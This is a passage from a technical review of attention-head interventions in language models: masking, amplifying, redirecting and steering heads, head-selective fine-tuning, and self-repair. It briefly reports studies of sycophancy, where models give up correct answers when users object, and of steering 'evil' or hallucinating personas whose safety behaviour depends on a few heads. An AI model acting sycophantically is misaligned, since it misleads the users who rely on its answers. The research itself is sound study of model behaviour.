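Basile and colleagues flipped or amplified heads mainly to check what the heads do. Someone who wants to steer a model, changing its behaviour while it runs without retraining it, also needs to know how much the change harms performance on other tasks and whether a better prompt would have the same effect.

A gate of 0 switches a head off, and a gate above 1 amplifies it. Changing the attention weights Aᵢⱼ redirects the head to other parts of the text. An experimenter can also add a fixed vector to the head's output.

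### Switching off heads that repeat the context

If a prompt contains "Paris is part of France" and then asks which country Tokyo is in, "France" becomes a more likely answer. Niu and colleagues (2025) called this tendency to favour words from the prompt "contextual entrainment" and traced it to a small set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to whole sentences. They measure how much a sentence's average log-probability per token rises when the sentence is also in the prompt. The effect is only slightly weaker in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the rise for opinion statements was 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters and 3.35 at 32 billion.

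To find the heads responsible, they trained masks with an on/off entry for each head, much as Guo and colleagues did to select tasks in audio models. But here the training suppresses a behaviour:

loss = softplus(L_c − L_r) + KL + 2 × share of heads switched off

L_c is the average log-probability per token of the sentence in the prompt, and L_r is that of the answer the model gives when the prompt contains only the question. The function softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) approaches zero once L_r is well above L_c, so widening the gap further barely reduces the loss. The KL term measures how much the mask changes the model's predictions when there is no context, and the last term penalises switching off many heads.

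Liu and Chu trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations, such as which country a city is in. They call a head "shared" if at least 8 of the 16 masks switch it off, which was true of 2% to 4% of the heads. The table gives averages over six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The context is a true statement about a different pair from the same relation, as in the Paris example.

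| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| From the relation's own mask | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Shared | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

An entrainment of 2.02 means that each token of the distracting sentence becomes about 7.5 times as probable when the sentence is in the prompt. With the shared heads off, the factor is still about 3. Removing the effect almost completely requires a separate mask for each relation, and those masks lower accuracy on plain questions more than switching off the shared heads does. The distracting sentence lowers the intact models' accuracy by 16.8 points, and switching off the shared heads recovers 3.8 of them.

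The results behind the averages also differ widely between models. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, switching off the shared heads raised accuracy with context from 77.7% to 82.2%, close to the 82.8% that the intact model reached without distraction. In the base version of Gemma, switching off random heads worked better on both measures. Without context, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.8% with the shared heads off, but only to 56.9% with random heads off. With context, it rose from 7.8% to 9.3% with the shared heads off and to 10.4% with random heads off.

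On average, the models lost fewer points without the shared heads than without random ones, mostly because of the base version of Mistral, which lost 2.7 points without the shared heads and 11.9 without random ones. The other five models lost an average of about 2.2 and 2.5 points, respectively. The random-head control therefore strongly supports the claim that the shared heads cause entrainment, but gives less support to the claim that switching them off does unusually little harm.

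The masking tests also don't cover cases where entrainment is useful. The context in these tests never contained the right answer, so ignoring it could only improve the model's performance. When people ask a model to quote a contract or answer from a search result, they want it to repeat what is in the prompt, and that may depend on the same heads.

### Amplifying heads that choose between image and text

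In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied questions where an image supports one answer, an accompanying text supports another, and the instruction states which source to follow. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts both images and text. By blocking attention between different parts of the prompt, they found that evidence from both sources reaches the answer mainly through the instruction tokens, so they looked for heads that act there.

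Heads were ranked using the logit lens. Each answer's score is the highest among up to ten synonyms, and the margin is the score of the answer from the requested source minus the score of the other answer. A head's effect is the change in this margin when its output alone is added to the residual stream. For example, if the requested answer scores 5 and the other 6 before the head's output is added, and they score 7 and 6.5 afterwards, the margin rises from −1 to 0.5, so the head's effect is 1.5.

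Only a few heads in the later layers had large effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ranked heads separately for following the text and for following the image, and only five heads were in the top 40 of both rankings.

They then multiplied the outputs of the top 30 heads at the instruction tokens, using only examples in which the model had followed the wrong source. With these heads amplified, the model followed the right source in about 60% of these cases. Amplifying random heads, or only heads that were on both lists, had smaller effects. The success rate rose with the multiplier and then levelled off, but fell to nearly zero at a multiplier of 18.

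Because every example started as a failure, the success rate could only rise. The net benefit also depends on how many correct answers amplification makes wrong. The use of separate lists also leaves it unclear whether a head on the text list strengthens whichever source the instruction names or always favours the text. In the second case, amplifying the list doesn't make the model better at following instructions, and some other program would have to read the instruction first and choose the list. Amplifying the text list while the instruction asks for the image would distinguish these possibilities.

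In a more practical test, the model wrote captions for photographs that came with misleading text. The image was always the right source, so there was only one list of heads to choose. Amplifying the top 30 heads raised the CIDEr score for caption quality from 18.6 to 23.5, while amplifying random heads raised it only to 18.8. The METEOR score barely changed.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues switched off the same number of heads to estimate the harm to other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.3% to 66.9%, and accuracy on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 66.4% to 65.3%. The model's ability to read text in images did not decline. Other tasks therefore hardly need these heads, but this is little evidence of how much harm amplifying them would do. A head that contributes almost nothing to a task can still disrupt it when its output is multiplied by ten, as the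 collapse at 18 suggests.

### Redirecting attention to marked text

Scaling a head's output strengthens everything the head has gathered. PASTA, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, changes where the head gathers it from. The user marks part of the prompt, such as an instruction at the end of a long biography. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on all unmarked tokens by a small number α and rescales the weights so that they again sum to 1:

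A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Cᵢ if token j is marked, and αAᵢⱼ / Cᵢ otherwise

where Cᵢ is the sum of the weights before rescaling. They set α to 0.01. If a head puts 20% of its attention on the instruction and 80% on the biography, the two parts become 0.2 and 0.008 before rescaling, so the instruction ends up with about 96%.

Redirecting every head made LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, perform worse than leaving it alone, probably because the model also needs the biography. PASTA therefore first "profiles" the heads. For each of four tasks, Zhang, Singh and colleagues redirected one head at a time, tested the model on 1,000 examples and ranked the heads by the result. They took the best 300 to 500 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads for each task and kept only those on all four lists.

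The tasks were to give a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format; replace "she" and "he" with "they"; work out an occupation from a biography; and answer using a new fact that contradicts an old one. In the last two, the marked text was the useful evidence rather than an instruction.

Heads that do well on several tasks might transfer better to a new one. A head can rank high on the JSON task because redirecting it makes curly brackets more likely, or by chance on those 1,000 examples, and neither would help with pronouns. A head that helps with all four tasks is more likely to do something they have in common, such as passing on information from whatever text the user has marked.

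The table gives the average score over the four tasks, in per cent.

| Method | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.3 | 45.0 |
| Prompt with three examples | 73.5 | 59.7 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the other three tasks | 85.9 | 77.8 |
| PASTA, heads on all four lists | 95.5 | 85.2 |
| PASTA, heads on any of the lists | 92.2 | 88.2 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the tested task alone | 96.6 | 93.3 |

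Heads chosen on three tasks helped with a fourth, so they transfer. It is still unknown whether they transfer better than heads chosen on a single task, because Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested single-task heads only on the task used to choose them. On those tasks, single-task heads gave the best average result in both models. In GPT-J, combining the lists of heads chosen for each task also worked better than keeping only the heads the lists shared.

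The lists may have little in common. In LLaMA-7B, lists of 300, 400 and 500 heads had 25, 53 and 86 heads in common. If these counts refer to all four tasks, random lists would have shared about 8, 24 and 58. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, lists of 250 to 350 heads shared between 52 and 153, compared with about 43 to 167 for random lists. The rankings therefore agreed more than chance in LLaMA-7B but hardly more than chance in GPT-J, which might explain why keeping only the common heads worked less well in GPT-J.

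In the JSON task, redirecting heads improved the format but made the answers less accurate. With heads from the other three tasks, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON in 88.2% of cases, up from 60.0%, but the share of answers with the right occupation fell from 54.9% to 49.1%. With heads from all four lists, GPT-J's share of valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, while its share of right occupations fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. As PASTA redirects more heads, the model follows the marked instruction more closely, but eventually it neglects the text the instruction applies to. Zhang, Singh and colleagues recommend redirecting 50 to 150 heads.

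They compared redirecting their selected heads with redirecting all heads, whole layers and single heads. Results varied greatly from head to head, so the choice of heads matters. They did not test a random set of the same size, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from profiling. The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because profiling uses 4,000 labelled examples and the prompts contain at most three. Someone with 4,000 examples could also fine-tune the model, but the comparison does not include fine-tuning.

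Profiling is slow because it tests every head on every task. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) needs fewer tests because it first redirects all the heads in one layer at a time, then tests single heads only in the best layers. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, searching the best six layers takes 32 + 6 × 32 = 224 tests instead of 1,024. The paper reports that the selected heads also work across tasks.

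### PASTA and prompting in a newer model

LLaMA-7B and GPT-J had no training in following instructions, so they had much room to improve. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues put asterisks around the important text, LLaMA-7B's average fell from 67.3% to 49.4%. Kang and Kim (2026) repeated the comparison with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. The first column of the table is an average over IFEval, GSM8K word problems with a required answer format, and a set of long-document tasks. The other columns cover only the word problems.

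| Method | Average | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 70.0 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Asterisks around the instruction | 71.4 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 71.2 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, original setting (α = 0.01) | 62.3 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, tuned (α = 0.1) | 71.0 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| DIRECTER | 76.5 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

In this model, a pair of asterisks did slightly better on average than tuned PASTA. On the word problems, examples in the prompt achieved the same formatting as PASTA and increased the number of problems the model solved, whereas PASTA reduced it. However, examples lowered scores on two of the three kinds of long-document task. In four other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, tuned PASTA changed IFEval accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.3 points. It also slightly lowered text quality in the 8B model, from 4.39 to 4.24 on a five-point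 scale, as judged by another language model.

Kang and Kim were testing a rival method, DIRECTER, and tuned PASTA only on IFEval, so PASTA might have done less harm with a setting chosen for mathematics. But Zhang, Singh and colleagues had already found the same pattern of better format and worse content on the JSON task.

DIRECTER steers whole layers rather than selected heads. It multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, at first in every layer, which changes how much attention those tokens receive. For each new token, it accepts the steered model's top choice if the unsteered model gives that choice at least half the probability of its own top choice. Otherwise, it steers half as many layers and tries again. For example, if the unsteered model's top choice is "therefore" at 40%, DIRECTER would accept an opening bracket at 25% but not a token at 15%.

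Adding this check to PASTA also removed much of the damage. So part of the damage comes from steering equally strongly at every token, even where the instruction has no bearing on the next word. Choosing the heads more carefully would not fix this.

### Adding a direction to chosen heads

All the interventions so far change the strength or the source of what a head already writes. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) adds something new to the output in order to make a model's answers more truthful. For each head, the method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true. It ranks the heads by the accuracy of their probes and shifts the outputs of the top K:

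r′ₕ = rₕ + α σₕ θₕ

Here rₕ is the head's output before the output projection, θₕ is the head's "truthful" direction, and σₕ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction. If α is 10 and σₕ is 0.3, the shift is 3. Scaling by σₕ adapts the shift to each head's normal range. The method leaves the other heads unchanged to disturb the model less. As with Ma and colleagues' classifier, an accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the information it detects.

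Other methods compute the steering direction by subtraction. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026), for example, subtracts each head's output on silence from its output on a recording. Todd and colleagues' function vectors are similar, but they are added directly to the residual stream.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used differences between activations to control a model's persona. They gave instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B system prompts that call for a trait, and neutral ones. The persona vector is the average activation under the trait prompts minus the average under the neutral prompts. They did this for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a persona of chronic helplessness.

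To find the source of a persona, they compared these vectors across layers. The direction in the residual stream changed sharply at one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, they scored each head by the dot product of its own contribution to the persona vector with the vector for the whole attention layer:

score of head h = (W_Oʰ Δrₕ) · Σₘ W_Oᵐ Δrₘ

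where Δ marks the difference between persona prompts and neutral prompts. A head scores high if it writes a large vector in the same direction as the layer as a whole. Three heads in each model scored high for all six personas, and Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Steering single heads in the layer confirmed that these three strengthened the personas, though the most effective of them differed from one persona to another.

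The heads are also necessary, at least as part of a larger group. Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen persona prompts and zeroed high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 one after another. The persona's trait faded quickly, while the text stayed coherent and the MMLU score held steady. Removing random heads did not do this. Because three of the personas concern safety, the result suggests that safety behaviour also depends partly on a few heads.

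Like function-vector heads, the three heads write different things in different cases, so switching them off to remove the evil persona would also affect the humorous one.

### A few heads or a whole layer?

Steering a model strongly enough often makes its text incoherent, and common benchmarks can miss this. When Izawa and colleagues added persona vectors to the residual stream, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was no longer coherent. Multiple-choice answers are only one letter long, so they are a poor test of whether the model can still write coherent long answers. The team therefore had GPT-4.1-mini rate free-form answers from 0 to 100 for both the trait and coherence, and checked its ratings against human ones.

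They then compared sites in the model at many steering strengths. For each coherence level from 80 up to the highest that all the methods could reach, they took the strongest trait expression a method achieved at that level or better, and averaged these values. They scored the suppression of traits that the prompt called for in a similar way. The table gives some of the results, and higher is better throughout.

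| Where the vector is added | Qwen: add humour | Llama: add "loser" | Llama: add hallucination | Llama: suppress humour | Llama: suppress "loser" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 | 40.7 | 63.6 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Output of the whole attention layer | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 | 89.1 | 95.3 |
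| Style Modulation Heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| The same heads plus opposing ones | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 | 88.7 | 77.7 |

Steering the chosen heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Their advantage over steering the whole attention output, the most direct test of heads against a layer, ranged from very large, as for humour in Qwen, to about 2 or 3 points for two of the personas in Llama. Also steering the heads that write in the opposite direction made the results worse, although Izawa and colleagues had suspected that those heads might protect coherence by counteracting an excessive style.

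The three exceptions in Llama all involved strengthening a safety-related persona, and in these steering worked best on the residual stream after attention. In such cases, residual-stream steering also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. Izawa and colleagues think that harmful answers require more than a style and depend on circuits beyond these heads. That would fit hallucination, where the model has to invent facts as well as sound confident.

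*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects, and steered them with vectors taken from probes. Steering attention heads reduced this behaviour the most and kept accuracy after the objection high. Steering the residual stream worked less well, and steering feed-forward blocks was sometimes worse than the baseline. The paper also tested random directions as a control for whether the direction matters. A control with random heads is needed to show whether the choice of heads matters.

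Izawa and colleagues explain the advantage of heads by noise. A persona vector measured in the residual stream also includes differences from earlier layers that have nothing to do with the persona, and steering amplifies them. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a more specific way in which steering can do harm. Adding a vector s to the residual stream changes a later head's query by W_Q s, if we ignore layer normalisation. The gap between the head's scores for tokens j and k then changes by

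(W_Q s) · (kⱼ − kₖ) / √dₖ

where kⱼ and kₖ are the two tokens' keys. Unless this product is zero, the head shifts its attention from one token to the other. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention, and steering moved attention away from such tokens, more so at greater strengths. A vector meant to change the model's tone can therefore make it overlook a number in the question. The paper's remedy is to project the steering so that it leaves attention to the important tokens intact.

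Adding the vector to only a few heads may reduce this problem, if the vector from those heads contains fewer irrelevant components. It doesn't rule the problem out, because the heads' outputs enter the same residual stream and reach the queries of later heads. The two remedies could be combined, and the choice of heads could also be combined with DIRECTER's check on every token.

Steering a few heads in one layer may be less effective in larger models. Izawa and colleagues also found Style Modulation Heads in Gemma 3 12B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token, but in both models the heads were spread over several attention layers. Izawa and colleagues suggest that models with more capacity may distribute an ability more widely. However, these two models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

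## Fine-tuning only the heads a task uses

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, but a list of task heads can also guide fine-tuning if training updates only those heads. The aim is to teach the model the task with less compute while preserving more of its existing abilities.

### Why tasks interfere

The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights a small step the other way. If tasks A and B share weights, a step for B also changes the loss on A, by approximately

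change in L_A ≈ −η Σₕ ∇ₕL_A · ∇ₕL_B

where η is the step size and ∇ₕ is the part of the gradient that belongs to head h. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the sum is negative and a step that improves B makes A worse.

Suppose two heads have one weight each, and the loss gradients are (3, 0.5) for task A and (−2, −4) for task B. With learning rate η, a gradient step on B that updates both heads lowers B's loss by 20η and raises A's by 8η. Updating only the second head lowers B's loss by 16η, which is 80% as much, and raises A's by 2η, which is a quarter as much.

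Shi and colleagues derive a general limit for very small steps:

|rate of change of L_A| ≤ G_A × G_B

Here G_A and G_B are the lengths of the gradients for tasks A and B, counting only the heads trained on B. The heads trained on B should therefore be ones with a large gradient for B and a small one for A. Choosing heads that were never trained on A is not enough, because the model may still use them for A.

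### Training each task's own heads

*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* applies this idea in a method called Important Attention-head Training. Li, Wang and colleagues first train a model on all tasks in the usual way. In the last part of training, they update only the heads with the highest importance scores for each task when training on that task. They continue to train everything outside the attention heads on all tasks.

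They tested the method on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2. Compared with ordinary multi-task training, it raised the average score across five models by 0.76 points. Each model also averaged 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than nine separate copies of it, each fine-tuned on one task.

Just over half of the 0.76 points comes from CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. BERT-large scored 60.5 on CoLA when trained on it alone, 56.8 after ordinary multi-task training and 60.0 with the new method. CoLA has about 8,600 training examples and MNLI about 393,000, so training on the larger tasks may have overwritten what the model needed for CoLA. Sharing a model between tasks can also help a small task. On RTE, which has only 2,490 examples and resembles MNLI, ordinary multi-task training raised BERT-large's score from 70.1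 to 79.0, and the new method added just 0.1.

The table compares the method with a random-head control in BERT-base. The last column gives accuracy on IMDB film reviews, a dataset outside GLUE, after training on four examples.

| Final part of multi-task training | GLUE average | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| All heads for every task | 82.64 | 72.21 |
| Random 30% of heads for each task | 82.71 | 77.81 |
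| Most important 30% for each task | 83.41 | 80.50 |

Randomly chosen heads give only 0.07 of the 0.77 points gained on GLUE, so the choice of heads accounts for nearly all of the benefit there. On IMDB, random heads give 5.6 of the 8.3 points. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that dividing up the shared parameters reduces interference even when the division is random. The IMDB results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 6.2 points, and the advantage shrinks with more data. It was 1.2 points with 32 examples, where the new method reached 83.3% and the ordinary model 82.1%.

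The GLUE result seems to depend more on each task training heads that strongly influence its own loss than on keeping the tasks apart. In the pruning experiments, the tasks' lists of important heads overlapped far more than random lists would. Random lists therefore separate the tasks better, yet they hardly helped, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

The timing of the restriction also matters. A similar method that restricts the heads from the start of training scored 80.1 on the GLUE test set with BERT-base, compared with 80.6 for the new method. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that the important heads are hard to identify before the model has specialised. This fits the weak separation they found in frozen BERT.

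### Choosing heads in larger models

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, freeze all the weights and learn a fixed vector to add to the output of each chosen head. *Inference-Time Intervention* also adds vectors to heads, but doesn't train them on the task. To choose the heads, LoFiT first learns a vector of scaling factors A for every head:

z ← (1 + A) ⊙ z

where z is the head's output before the output projection and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A penalty pushes the factors towards zero, and the heads with the longest vectors A win. The method then discards the factors and trains an offset v for each winner, so that z ← z + v.

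Yin and colleagues used at most 500 training examples per task. The tasks were TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; MQuAKE, which requires reasoning from an invented fact; and CLUTRR, which is about family relationships. Averaged over Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B, accuracy was about 38% without training, 69.4% with offsets on random heads and 73.4% with offsets on the selected 3%. Random heads gave nearly 90% of the gain. The choice of heads mattered most for TruthfulQA in Llama 2 7B, where accuracy was 58.1% with selected heads and 46.6% with random ones. On CLUTRR in the 13B model, accuracy was slightly higher with random heads.

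*ALPS* scores heads by their weights instead. It takes a copy of the model already fine-tuned on the task and multiplies each head's matrices together as W_Q W_Kᵀ W_V. A softmax turns the entries of the product into a probability distribution. The head's score is the Wasserstein distance (the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability) between this distribution and the same head's distribution in the original model. The method then fine-tunes the original model, updating only the 10% of heads with the highest scores.

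The table gives averages over eight tests of general ability, mathematics and code. It includes LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to 65,536.

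| What training changes in the heads | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 26.54 | 38.97 | 51.16 |
| No heads | 26.95 | 38.27 | 49.82 |
| Random 10% | 27.25 | 39.73 | 50.44 |
| Selected 10% | 29.29 | 40.70 | 52.41 |
| LoRA corrections | 28.22 | 40.12 | 51.18 |

Training the selected heads gave scores 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than training random heads, although these results have no error bars. The models still changed when all heads were frozen, so the rest of the network must have kept learning. On GSM8K, the 8B model scored 64.06% with all heads frozen and 64.13% with the selected heads trained, so training the heads added almost nothing there. On the harder MATH problems, training the selected heads raised the score from 15.48% to 22.48%.

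In *From Parameters to Data*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, selected the heads using less compute. They compared the original model with a copy trained for just 20 steps on 100 examples. When they repeated this with different examples, about 91% of the selected heads were the same. They also froze everything except the selected 10% of heads.

Fine-tuning only the selected heads on the full training data for word problems, dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions raised the average score of three models from 31.9 to 56.2. Fine-tuning random heads raised it to 46.6, about 60% of that gain. The gap of almost ten points is much wider than in *ALPS*, perhaps because *ALPS* also trained the feed-forward blocks, which could learn the task regardless of which heads were trained.

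Before reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues rank attention heads by gradient norm, then train only the top half. In two Qwen3 models, training the top half beat training the bottom half in all 12 comparisons. Training a random half beat training the top half in three of the 12, all in the smaller model. The random-half results come from a single run, while the top-half results are averages of three runs.

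Random heads may do so well because many heads contain usable information. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025), a study of robot control, tested how well groups of heads could classify tasks. Even the 20 worst-ranked heads reached 81.25% accuracy, and the team abandoned that way of choosing heads.

### Do tasks need different heads?

Yin and colleagues also trained offsets for one task on heads selected for another. This significantly lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE in all three models, by up to 10 points on TruthfulQA. In Llama 2 13B, heads selected for another task sometimes gave lower TruthfulQA accuracy than random heads. CLUTRR did not require heads selected for it, possibly because it is easier to learn.

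In the *ALPS* experiments, heads chosen with one set of general, mathematics and code datasets also worked on a second set covering the same kinds of task. The 8B model averaged 34.7 when only these heads were trained, 33.8 when random heads were trained and 32.8 when all heads were trained. About half of the gain over training all heads therefore came from training fewer of them, and in the 3B model the share was three quarters.

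Shi and colleagues found much less difference between tasks. Their head rankings for mathematics, coding and instruction following had correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, almost as high as those between rankings from separate samples of the same task (0.93 to 0.98). This is consistent with the LoFiT result, because a correlation over all heads can be high while the top 3% differ. But the high correlations do mean that the top half of such a ranking consists mostly of heads that respond strongly to training on any of the three tasks.

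### Accuracy, cost and retention compared with LoRA

Any gain in accuracy over LoRA is small. On its three main tasks, LoFiT with 10% of heads scored 1.5 points higher than LoRA in Llama 2 7B, 0.5 higher in the 13B model and 1.2 lower in Gemma. On common-sense, question-answering and mathematics datasets, it scored 1.3 points lower in both Llama models. *ALPS* scored 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than LoRA, and the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues scored 2.0 higher on the full data. In each case, the team that proposed the method also ran the comparison.

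LoFiT needs much less storage than LoRA, with offsets for Llama 2 7B that take up about 12,000 numbers, compared with LoRA's 4.2 million. Even counting the scaling factors from the selection stage, it trains only about 3% as many parameters as LoRA. But training time doesn't fall in proportion, because every training step still has to run the whole model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that on the full data, including selection, their method took 54% as long as full fine-tuning, while LoFiT took 56% and LoRA 60%.

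They also advertise a sevenfold speed-up over full fine-tuning on data chosen by Nuggets, a slow selection method. That figure is for their complete method, which also trains on only a tenth of the data. The time saving over LoRA on the same selected data is between 16% and 22%.

The evidence is better for retention, the extent to which a model keeps its other abilities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on conversations and then tested its general knowledge:

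| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.23 | 88.14 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.34 | 61.89 |
| LoRA | 63.12 | 71.56 |
| Selected 10% of heads | 67.45 | 78.23 |

Training only the selected heads lowered the model's MMLU score by 6.8 points, compared with 11.1 for LoRA. The comparison did not include a control that trained randomly chosen heads, and LoRA used a high rank of 128, so a lower rank might also have reduced the loss. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal performance on the new task.

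*ALPS* did include random heads in a similar test. On the same two benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 73.2 before training, 57.9 after training all heads, 58.8 after training random heads and 61.1 after training selected ones. Selecting the heads helped, but the model still lost about 12 points. When every head was frozen and the rest of the network could change, the average fell to 36.0, so freezing the heads alone does not preserve the model's knowledge.

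LoFiT changes far less of the model and, in its own test, did not lower average performance on other tasks. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA with LoFiT raised its average on three other question-answering tests from 60.0 to 60.5, while training with LoRA lowered it to 58.8.

### Separate heads for successive tasks

Forgetting is a particular problem when a model learns one task after another. Shi and colleagues tried giving each task its own heads. In one scheme, training on the first task updates the top half of the heads in that task's ranking, and training on the second task updates the rest. In another, the tasks alternately receive their highest-ranked heads that are still free. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B trained first on coding and then on instruction following.

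| What each task trains | Coding before second task | Coding after second task | Instructions after second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, then the rest | 69.0 | 68.3 | 53.1 |
| Heads picked in turn | 68.0 | 64.3 | 55.5 |
| All heads | 65.1 | 54.8 | 62.2 |
| Whole model | 66.4 | 65.9 | 56.0 |

Training each task on separate heads prevented most of the forgetting seen when both tasks trained all heads, but the model learnt the second task less well. Training the whole model also caused little forgetting and gave a better result on instructions than either scheme. The whole-model runs used a third of the learning rate, so large steps may explain part of the damage in the all-heads runs. The experiments also lacked a control that divided the heads at random.

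Separating the heads by task can lower the score on the second task even when there is little forgetting to prevent. When Qwen3-1.7B learnt instructions first and mathematics second, no method lowered the instruction score by more than 0.3 points on the main test. The mathematics score was 35.7% when all heads were trained, but 30.5% and 33.9% with the two separation schemes.

Shi and colleagues tested where the first task's learning was stored by resetting that task's heads to their original weights after training on the second task. In Qwen3-4B, trained on mathematics and then instructions with the top-half scheme, this lowered the mathematics score by 17.4 points and raised the instruction score by 0.8. An engineer could therefore undo most of one task's training and keep the other's. The separation was less clear for coding followed by instructions. With heads picked in turn, resetting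 the coding heads lowered the main coding score by only 0.8 points and raised the score on a second coding test by 6.0.

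## What head interventions can and cannot show

In pruning, patching, gating and steering experiments, researchers change some heads and infer what those heads do from how the model's behaviour changes. This inference can be wrong if other components respond to the change, if the change damages the model in some unrelated way, or if a single head is the wrong unit to study.

### When other components make up for a missing head

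A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct token at the model's last step. Its total effect also includes the output's influence on that score through later heads and feed-forward blocks. A knock-out measures the total effect, so one would expect the measured effect of a helpful component to be at least as large as its direct effect.

In *The Hydra Effect*, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often then added more to the correct answer's score than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the likeliest token, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

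Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head raised the score.

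Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is a less serious problem than it sounds for anyone looking for the most important heads. It is usually incomplete, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that underestimating their importance rarely changes which ones stand out. Self-repair is more likely to distort comparisons between tasks. If the heads for translation have backups and those for arithmetic don't, knocking out heads will make arithmetic look more localised, even if the intact model uses equally few heads for both.

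### Searching again after the first removal

The best-known backup heads are in GPT-2 Small. When the prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads copy "Mary" into the prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between the scores of the right and wrong names. Removing all three heads lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution. Removing the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects.

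To find such backups, Gong and colleagues test every remaining head u twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads S already missing:

backup score of u = effect of removing u without S − effect of removing u with S

If removing a head changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.8 once the main heads are gone, its backup score is the difference, 0.7. A head with an effect of 0.5 both times scores 0, however important it is, because it does not take over from the main heads. In the name task, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues started from the wrong three heads, matched for damage and depth, the figure fell to 40%, so the method does not simply pick out heads that matter in any damaged model.

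The method needs a starting list of main heads, and the evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head, the ranking agreed only slightly with the amount of repair each head did (0.12 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The principle is still useful for disabling an ability. Bair and colleagues' full greedy search already applies a version of it, which may be why it did more damage than their one-shot search.

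### Repair or a missing counterweight?

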